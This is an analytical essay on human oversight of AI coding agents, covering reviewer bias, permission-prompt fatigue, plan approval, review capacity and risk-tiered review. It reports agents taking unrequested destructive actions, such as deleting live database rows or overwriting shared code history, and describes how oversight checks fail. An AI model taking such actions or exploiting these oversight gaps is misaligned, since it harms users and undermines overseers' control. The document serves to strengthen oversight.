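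Studies do not always find escalation. Białek and colleagues gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about one and a half times as many people as in the original study, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising line. However, the replication left out a step in which Staw asked people to briefly justify their first choice. Białek and colleagues also list mixed results from earlier attempts, including one that found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's results.

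These experiments also differ from code review in two ways. The participants spent imaginary money, and those who escalated already knew that the project was doing badly, whereas a reviewer usually has to discover the problem first. It is reasonable to expect an engineer's earlier decisions to bias her judgement somewhat in some reviews, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming a large effect in all of them.

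### When a new person has the same bias

The usual explanation of escalation is that people want to justify themselves. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) proposes a simpler explanation, which is that people who choose an option usually prefer it and keep preferring it when the results are poor. In two experiments, participants who had not made the first choice but preferred the same option invested about as much in it, and persisted about as long, as those who had chosen it. When the researchers controlled for preference, responsibility for the first choice had no further effect.

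If that is right, a company can replace the engineer with someone who has never seen the change and still get much the same bias. Suppose the security reviewer has always liked reset codes sent by text message and would have designed the feature the same way. He has no decision of his own to defend, but he may still underrate evidence against the design. A colleague who prefers another method would probably look harder for faults, though she might also object to things that work.

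Commitment to a decision can also pass from one person to another through their relationship. The usual advice for a failing project is to hand it to a new decision-maker. *Vicarious entrapment* (2009) tested that advice in three studies and found that it worked less well when the newcomer felt connected to the first decision-maker, either by taking that person's perspective or because the two depended on each other. Connected newcomers justified the earlier decision as if it were their own and invested more in it. This is the best experimental support here for treating familiarity as a threat in its own right.

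Handing over the decision still has some support outside the laboratory. In a working organisation, Dunegan and colleagues (1989) found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. For agent work, that favours a separate reviewer, but one who shares the engineer's preferences or feels loyal to her may add less than the role map suggests.

### Relying on the agent and thinking in its terms

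Automation bias can affect the security reviewer as much as the engineer, because it does not depend on having made an earlier choice. IESBA describes it as favouring an automated system's output even when human reasoning or contradictory information raises questions about it. Relying on a dependable tool is sensible until there is a reason to doubt it. If the engineer notices that the code never counts wrong guesses but decides that the agent must have dealt with this somewhere else, her reliance is no longer sensible.

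Having the formal power to decide does not protect people from this influence. Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Chen, who found that giving decision-makers an algorithm's risk assessments could systematically change their decisions and sometimes make those decisions worse or less fair. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a publication from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that automation does not affect human judgement as one flawed assumption about oversight.

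The AI Act's approach to automation bias is to warn people about it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. An engineer who knows all about automation bias may still have only four minutes to read 600 lines. Approving many requests in a row can also wear down her attention.

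A less obvious error is to judge the work in the terms that the agent supplied. Suppose the agent ends with a summary saying that reset codes are random, have six digits and expire after an hour. The engineer checks all three statements against the code and finds them true. She may doubt every word the agent writes, but she has taken her list of things to check from the summary, which doesn't mention a limit on wrong guesses. IESBA describes a related error, anchoring bias, in which a first piece of information keeps people from properly assessing what comes later.

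The engineer read the agent's plan, corrected it and then watched the agent carry it out, so she has been exposed to the agent's terms for longer than someone who reads only the summary. By the time she approves the result, she may mistake the plan's way of dividing up the problem for the problem itself.

To judge how far this has gone, Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. If so, the system has only added information. If the judgement depends for its content on the system's way of representing the problem, the system has become part of how the person thinks. They accept that this is a matter of degree and that measuring it will take empirical work. A rough version of the test for the engineer is whether she could list what a safe password reset needs without looking at the agent's plan.

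Companies tend to respond to conflicts of interest by changing incentives and reporting lines. Those changes can help with self-interest and intimidation, but they do little for a reviewer who sincerely prefers the design, trusts the agent too much, or has adopted the agent's list of things to check.

None of these experiments compared people reviewing their own agent's work with people reviewing someone else's. They support the individual mechanisms to varying degrees, but they can't show how many more flaws the engineer would miss than a colleague of equal skill. A direct test would give the same flawed change to the person who had directed the agent and to others who had not. It would also have to control for how well each reviewer knew the code, because the engineer's knowledge could offset some or all of her bias.

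### Whether responsibility makes people careful

Many engineers would object that the person who is held responsible for a feature has the best reason to check it. If password resets fail at night, the company will wake the engineer, not the security reviewer. On this view, separating the roles could make matters worse, because each person may assume that the other has checked the feature properly.

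The experiments by Schultze and colleagues give this objection some support. Students who were responsible for the failing investment did not avoid bad news. They read as many reports as the others, although the limit of six may have hidden a difference, since students read 5.8 on average. But they rated the reports differently. Responsibility may therefore make people worse at weighing what they find without reducing their effort.

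Publicity did not solve the problem either. In the experiment with 204 students, those who made the first decision also believed that the researchers would show their photograph and decisions at a scientific conference, but they still invested more in the failing division than the other students did. Because only they expected this publicity, the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect of making the first decision.

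It may matter whether people have to answer for how things turned out (*outcome accountability*) or for how they reached the decision (*process accountability*). Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that process accountability reduced escalation while outcome accountability tended to increase it. That would count against the engineers' objection, since being woken at three in the morning is accountability for the outcome. But the result is now in doubt. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, and records it as failed. The first of that attempt's two experiments kept as close as possible to the original materials and procedure.

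Research on judgement in general is more favourable to process accountability. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability improved the quality of judgement compared with outcome accountability, but the researchers reject the view that it is always better.

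Responsibility also helps only if the person can act on it. TechDispatch cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails. An engineer who must sign off 40 agent changes a day is responsible for all of them but has time to understand perhaps five. The company can blame her for flaws in the other 35, but she is no more likely to find them because she signed.

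So the objection is strongest for an engineer who has time to check, knows the code and must explain to somebody how she checked it. For the password feature, she might have to show which attacks she tried and why she thought a code could safely stay valid for an hour. She would have to do this before release, when nobody yet knows whether the feature will fail. Having to justify the hour might lead her to work out how many guesses an attacker could make in that time, though she would still decide for herself whether her answer was good enough.

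## What approvals given during the work catch and miss

The engineer checks her agent's work at four points. She approves a plan, answers permission prompts, interrupts when she sees a mistake, and reads the finished pull request. She looks at something different each time, so she may miss an error at one point that would be obvious at another.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers put a lot of effort into planning and talked most about reviewing results, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, so people who leave agents running for hours may work differently.

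### Approving single actions

Permission prompts are the easiest of these checks to test, because a researcher can change one prompt and see whether anybody notices. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by the agent's maker, Anthropic, describes one such experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text was different.

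Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also tested the commands with auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges risky actions before the agent carries them out. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked six that the classifier had allowed.

If a company had combined the two checks and stopped a command whenever either the person or the classifier objected, it would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than with the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 commands. People would have blocked about 16 of those if they had been as good at spotting them as they were at spotting the rest, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

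Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives as a reason for replacing prompts. But each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of that prompt was randomized. Fatigue also can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers approved about five out of six even early in a session. More breaks would therefore not have made the prompts a reliable safeguard.

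It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and an engineer might read more carefully if the command could delete her own company's data. But people who know somebody is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The gap of 75 percentage points is probably too wide for these problems to explain fully, but they could easily make 13.6% a poor estimate of what an engineer would catch in her own code.

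Data from ordinary use is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a careful person would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were harmless. It is more revealing that so many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. These included rules that allow any command (5%) and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python (43%), which permit almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

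Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live customer database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

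But those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the rate among all sessions also depends on how many the safety systems flag. If they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 500 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would have 12 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 and manual approval about six, even though a larger share of the flagged manual sessions were seriously harmful. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also choose their own mode, and some may switch to manual approval because the work is risky.

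People judged single actions much better in another experiment than in Anthropic's, where they did far worse than an automated reviewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports how 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance. The third group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the seven excessive actions than the first, and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer. People who judged each action therefore did at least as well as the automated reviewer.

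Several differences could explain this. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts and had just practised on examples of each kind of action. They also judged actions like payments and deletions, which are easier to understand than a line of shell code. If that last difference matters, an engineer would do better with a prompt that read "this will delete 4,000 customer records" than with one that showed only the command.

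The rules failed because they sent most of the decisions back to participants during the day. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet let more overreaching actions through, so a company can't assume that people will read prompts more carefully just because there are fewer of them.

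### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Users may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer a different approach, and it is easy to say so before the work begins. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many faults they find in them.

Some evidence suggests that approving an agent's plan makes errors rarer without making the person much better at catching those that remain. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took problematic actions less often under the arrangements built around a plan, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve to the same degree.

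Approving a plan can even give people a reason to look less closely. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, several of whom treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do and checked it instead of the code. One said he did not care what the agent did in between. This saves time as long as the agent follows the plan.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used a single fly's data to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed that the agent had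 succeeded. The lead researcher later called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Approving the plan could not have caught this error, because the intended method was sound. Checking the answer did not catch it either. The team found it only by going back through the steps the agent had actually taken. Approving a plan also does not reveal a requirement that everybody has forgotten, such as the limit on wrong guesses.

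Planning has another drawback for anyone who will later review the work. When an agent's plan kept missing the point, one of the developers in the interview study wrote the central piece of code himself and gave it to the agent. The biology laboratory similarly debated how much of the method to put in its instructions. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, while a long one risked giving away the solution, which would stop the test from measuring what the agent could do. A detailed plan may well help the engineer get a better feature, but she will then be reviewing more of her own work.

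### Watching and interrupting

Watching lets a participant stop an error before the agent builds on it, but most of the developers in the interview study never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. The developers relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer also found that interrupting an agent to correct it rarely got the agent back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

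Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also skipped the reasoning that agents displayed, because it was too long or took too much time. One thought that following it closely would make him someone who maintains AI rather than someone who benefits from it. Even a simple job can produce a long record. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lay farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their record came to 7,230 words.

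A person who knows the subject can sometimes check one well-chosen indicator instead. In another task at the biology laboratory, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that pattern is missing, something has already gone wrong with the data. He could check for it in a few seconds, without reading any of the agent's reasoning.

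Even this check could miss a numbering error. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The plot would look normal because the two lines would still alternate.

Chen and colleagues concluded from their participants' accounts that whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. A stop button is of little use to an engineer who sees the agent editing an ordinary-looking file and has no reason to think this edit matters more than the last 30.

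### Reading the result

Participants have more time when the work is finished, and most use some of it to check, but it is hard to choose a check that would reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

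In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond running the supplied tests. In 23 tasks, the extra checks were generic, such as running the given example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants checked for a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the fault. Five times, the person had that evidence on the screen and did not see what it meant.

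A useful check requires asking what could go wrong with a specific part of the work. In one task, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible but would not expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, the participant has to ask what could go wrong with refunds in particular.

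The tasks were short, and the share of faults that people fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so 39% is not a general rate. One participant said the work felt unimportant and he would check more if the stakes were high. Nobody else reviewed the same code, so the experiment can't show whether an outsider would have found more.

Better summaries of the agent's work may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies using a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three of those six participants noticed the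 guess, but none of the three got the right answer.

In the second study, people judged an agent's finished work using different kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries, but the participants' explanations are consistent with it. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

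The researchers then built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the full record. In the third study, people judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 12. They found errors faster with the new display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the higher confidence.

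### Whether oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures are likely to get worse. Their position paper, which reports no new experiment, starts from the role duality that Baum and Laux describe. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer": an agent produces more than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so she starts to approve by habit while her own skills fade from lack of use.

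Finally, they argue that training could make careful review even harder. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce agents that write confident, simplified summaries, even if nobody intends that.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session. The claim that people lose skill over months or years rests on Bainbridge's older argument about industrial plants and on early studies of AI use. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as potential, and no study described here has observed it. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the account of the biology laboratory, so these three works do not independently confirm one another.

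Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

The experiment with planted faults offers some support to both sides. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. People can therefore improve quickly when they learn what they missed, but in ordinary work they may not learn it for months, if at all.

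Frequent use of agents alone did not make participants better at finding faults, but those who knew Python well were better at it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. If working with agents erodes programming skill, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, it would weaken the ability that seems to matter most for finding faults.

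The effect of feedback may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they are weak evidence that an engineer who has just caught her agent in a mistake may not stay alert for long.

### Which checks to leave with participants

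*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends asking for human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That makes sense for routine actions, but Passi and Singh share Bainbridge's concern that people watch a reliable system less closely. A company that still requires a few approvals for a reliable agent therefore can't assume that anyone reads the requests carefully.

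The best questions to leave with the engineer are about what she meant, which is where Anthropic's classifier is weakest. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent was about to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user would have known at once whether she wanted that, but a security reviewer who saw the change the next day would not.

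An automated check can screen routine commands, and reviewers can audit a sample for what it missed. The engineer should still approve or reject any action that the agent cannot undo and that she did not clearly ask for. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. The approval prompt should describe the consequence in plain words, since few people can judge a long command at a glance.

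She should also keep the step of approving the plan, since a correction at that stage saves the most work. But nobody should count that approval as a review of the code. While the agent works, she can watch for one or two signs she chose beforehand, such as changes to files that have nothing to do with passwords.

When the agent finishes, she should read the pull request first, because she is most likely to notice if it has built the wrong thing. She can try the feature with her own phone, send back whatever doesn't work, and write down which tests she ran. The security reviewer then knows that the feature does what she wanted, but he still has to find out whether a stranger could use it to get into her account.

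## Deciding which work needs a separate reviewer

Checking whether a stranger could break into an account takes time, and the security reviewer has other pull requests waiting. Suppose the company's agents open 300 a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, or 500 hours in a five-day week. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). Reviewing all the agents' pull requests would therefore take 50 people at ten hours a week each, or more than 80 at six.

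Hiring may not close the gap for long. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the average change roughly doubled in length. Agents accounted for most of the additional changes. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

Reviewers who can't keep up tend to keep approving changes but read them less thoroughly. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they now failed more often to review as thoroughly as they wanted than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said they failed less often. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the web company used to require human approval for every change to its largest code repository. More than half of those approvals came without comments, and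 18% took less than five minutes. These approvals are poor evidence that anyone checked the changes, though some of the changes probably had nothing wrong with them.

Sending more work to a tired reviewer could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first 25 he sees, then gets steadily worse until he catches only one in five. When the system sent him all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent him only the 64% that looked riskiest. Turan assumed this decline instead of measuring it, so the simulation can show the effect of fatigue but not how quickly real reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers did block fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

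A company can also make its agents produce less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when the work exceeds that limit. Companies that bought agents for their speed will be reluctant to limit their output, so most will have to choose which changes a separate person reads.

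### Five questions about a change

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how much an AI system may do without approval:

- *Consequence*: how much harm would follow if the change were wrong?
- *Reversibility*: can the company undo the change, and how quickly? Ghanem gives this criterion the most weight.
- *Time-criticality*: must the decision come sooner than a competent person could review it?
- *Verifiability*: is there a test that does not depend on the agent's own judgement? Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs count for most. A second AI model counts only if measurements show that it doesn't tend to miss the same flaws as the agent.
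- *Adversarial exposure*: could an attacker influence the material the agent works from, or does the change affect the checking system itself?

The answers determine the highest of five levels of autonomy that the system may have:

- **L0, manual:** a person does the work, perhaps with information from the machine.
- **L1, advisory:** the machine proposes, and a person decides and acts.
- **L2, approved:** the machine prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves it.
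- **L3, bounded:** the machine acts without individual approval inside limits that a person has set. Someone can stop it at any time and audits a sample afterwards.
- **L4, full:** the machine acts, and people hear about it later or not at all.

An action qualifies for L4 only if the company can undo it quickly and automatically, the possible harm is low, a good independent test exists and attackers have little influence over it. An action that fails one of these conditions drops to L3, which also covers urgent actions that are easy to undo or easy to test. Serious or irreversible actions belong at L2 if there is time to review them. L1 is for cases with no good independent test where the harm could be serious or an attacker could interfere. Ghanem leaves the accountable owner to decide what counts as "high" or "low".

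The levels determine whether a person must approve a change, but not which person. Ghanem requires independence, so the password company needs a separate reviewer for each L2 change and a separate auditor for the L3 sample.

### Applying them to four changes

None of these four changes is urgent, so the table leaves out time:

| Change | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Independent test | Exposure to attackers | Result |
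|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a help page | Low | Yes, in minutes | None | Low | L3: merge it, audit a sample |
| Reorganise the invoice code without changing what it does (a refactor) | Moderate | Yes, before invoices go out | Good tests that existed before the change | Low | L3: merge it if the tests pass, audit a sample |
| Change how login works | High | The code, yes; a stolen account, no | Partial | High | L2: separate reviewer approves it first |
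| Change a test or the specification | Can affect every later change | Only once somebody notices | None | High | A person always decides |

The help page falls short of L4 because no automatic test can check whether its sentences are true. Documentation needs more care than this if it contains standing instructions that agents read before each task, because editing it is closer to changing the specification.

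Many reviewers would be stricter about the refactor. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners whether they would accept various changes without further explanation once the automatic tests had passed. For a refactor, 52.3% would accept one written by a person and 19.7% one written by an AI system, the largest gap in the survey. The true effect of AI authorship may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. The respondents' caution is still reasonable. Tests can miss a change in behaviour that nobody thought to test, so the reliability of the L3 rating depends on how good the tests for the invoice code are.

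*The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) offers a rule that is easier to apply, based only on how far a change reaches and how easily the company can reverse it. Changes to what other parts of the system rely on need approval, while an agent may make internal changes alone. But an agent could rewrite how the login code counts wrong guesses without changing anything that other parts rely on. The rule would let that change through unless somebody had recorded the guess limit as a fixed requirement, whereas Ghanem's questions about harm and attackers would stop it.

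### Changes to the checks themselves

Suppose the company has now limited wrong guesses, and a test enters six wrong codes and checks for a refusal. An agent working on another feature breaks this test and deletes it as out of date. The pull request is small, the remaining tests pass, and customers notice nothing. But a later change could remove the guess limit and still pass every test.

A faulty check can do wider damage than a faulty feature because it can let through flaws in any later change that relies on it. The company would go on treating those changes as well tested. The engineer also has a reason to remove a test that is holding up her feature, and she can't use the remaining tests to find out whether the deleted one mattered, so someone else has to decide whether to remove it. Ghanem lets only people change specifications or acceptance criteria, disable a control, or change the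 limits within which an agent may act.

Companies are often more relaxed about tests. Vercel puts them in its low-risk class. Meta's automated reviewer counts added tests as a sign of safety. But Adams and colleagues say that Meta blocks automatic merging of agent instructions whose names contain words such as "test", so that nobody automates changes to the testing system without human oversight.

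The evidence does not suggest that agents are unusually likely to tamper with tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Those with agent involvement were more likely to add tests but less likely to modify or delete them. These counts don't show whether a modification weakened a test, but they are a reason to apply the rule to people's changes as well as agents'.

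Adding a test usually doesn't weaken the existing ones, so it needs less control than changing or deleting a test. The exception is a new test used to justify skipping review of other work. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) calls for review of generated tests when they protect critical code or replace existing tests.

### Three ways to spend ten hours

Suppose the company has five reviewers with two hours a day each. They could spend two minutes on each of the 300 changes, or 20 minutes on each of 30. They could pick those 30 at random or take the riskiest.

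To compare these policies, we assume that 15 of the 300 changes (5%) have a serious flaw. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) found that about 5% of changes released at Amazon Prime Video led to incidents. We also guess that a 20-minute review finds 60% of flaws and a two-minute look finds 10%. Finally, we assume that the riskiest tenth of changes contains 60% of the flaws, the example Adams and colleagues give of how Meta's risk score can work.

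The number of flaws found is then the number of flawed changes that reviewers open, multiplied by the chance of finding each flaw:

| Policy | Flawed changes opened | Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval of all 300 | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Full review of a random 30 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.9 |
| Full review of the riskiest 30 | 9 | 60% | 5.4 |

Reviewing everything would find nine flaws but take 100 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would find more than half as many in 10 hours, but it would still miss almost ten flaws a day.

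Which policy catches the most flaws depends on the share people catch in two minutes. The 5% flaw rate doesn't affect the ranking, because lowering it to 1% would cut all three results to a fifth. Reviewing a random tenth catches 6% of all flaws (a tenth of 60%), so quick approval does better if it catches more than that. Quick approval does better than reviewing the riskiest tenth only if it catches more than 36%. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, which falls between those two thresholds, but the rate may be different for pull requests.

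The other important assumption is how well the company can rank changes by risk. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested older models at Meta. The tenth of changes that a simple statistical model ranked riskiest contained 27.9% of those that had caused severe faults. A language model trained for the task raised that to about 42%. With those rankings, the reviewers would find 2.5 and 3.8 flaws a day, respectively, instead of 5.4. If the ranking were no better than chance, they would find 0.9.

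A general-purpose language model may be worse than a specialised model at ranking changes by risk. Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, a few examples and asked it to identify risky changes. It found 78% of them, but about five out of six changes it marked as risky were safe. If 5% of changes were flawed, reviewers would have to read about a quarter of all changes to check every one it marked. A model trained on features of the code found a similar share with few false alarms, although the researchers tested it on past data with only 149 risky changes. They also found that the complexity of the code predicted risk much better than the size of the change, so a rule that sends only long pull requests to review would miss many risky changes.

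Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions to check, auditing a sample of bounded work will catch more errors than approving every action. He presents this as a hypothesis, reports no test of it, and says the hypothesis would be wrong if people kept finding the same share of errors as the volume rose. In the example, a random sample catches fewer errors than quick approval, so the claim can't hold for every sample and every kind of approval. Customers may also encounter a flaw before an audit after the merge finds it, though the company can then correct the agent's instructions to prevent similar flaws.

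Evidence from companies that let low-risk changes skip human review is encouraging but limited. At Meta, changes that went through the automated system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system selects changes that look safe, so the lower rate mostly shows that it selects well and doesn't show what a human reviewer would have found in those changes.

Vercel has a better comparison, in which none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reversed, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed voluntarily. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and a company only reverses a change if someone notices a problem. A missing guess limit could go unnoticed for a year. Review didn't guarantee that risky work was safe either. The one change that caused an incident during the trial had been marked high-risk, and a person had reviewed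 and approved it.

### Who decides what counts as low risk

One reason to review more widely is that the risks from small changes can add up. Suppose the company allows five guesses per six-digit reset code and three codes a day, so an attacker gets 15 guesses a day at each account. One pull request raises the guess limit to 20 because customers mistype. A week later, another raises the code limit to 50 because text messages go missing. The first change alone would allow 60 guesses a day, and the second alone would allow 250. Together they allow 1,000, so an attacker who tries 1,000 accounts can expect to get into about one a day.

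Each pull request changes one number in a settings file that might not be on a list of sensitive login files. Meta once relied on experts' lists of risky locations. Abreu and colleagues say these lists reflected the experts' impressions, needed constant updating and held back harmless edits such as changes to comments.

Automatic labels can also be wrong. Vercel's classifier marks 8% of security changes as low-risk. It uses the author's title and description as well as the code, so the person or agent that wants a change merged supplies some of the evidence for its label. An engineer might avoid a day's wait by calling her change a refactor.

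Who sets the label can make a large difference, even when that person has no motive to skew it. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing different kinds of reviewer. It called 87 of them safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as a "cautious" one. Two human managers could plausibly differ as much.

The engineer and her agent should therefore not set the risk class of their own work. The accountable owner can write the classification rule and have software apply it. Anyone should be able to raise a change's risk class, but only someone outside the work should be able to lower it. Ghanem likewise wants a record of who approved each expansion of an agent's limits.

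The company can then test its labels by having reviewers read a random sample of low-risk changes. The software should draw the sample after the changes merge, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be reviewed. One extra hour a day is enough to review three of the 270 changes outside the riskiest tenth, or 300 in 100 working days. On the earlier assumptions, reviewers would find about four flaws in those 300. If they found nine, that would suggest low-risk changes were as likely to be flawed as the average change, and the owner should rewrite the rule. If they found none, the owner could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of low-risk changes had flaws that such a review would find.

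A sample of single changes would still probably miss the two edits to the guess limits, because each edit looks reasonable alone. To catch such problems, the auditor should sometimes examine a whole feature in its current form and work out how many guesses an attacker gets in a day.

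## Choosing the reviewer and the reporting line

Suppose a change to the login code needs a separate reviewer, but the security reviewer is on holiday. The engineer who directed the agent offers to approve it herself. A junior colleague who reports to her and has never seen the change is available, as is a developer who ran the login system until moving to another team in June. Each of them could probably understand the code. Whether they are independent enough to review it depends on what counts as taking part, which other industries have had to define in writing.

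### Five rules about who may review

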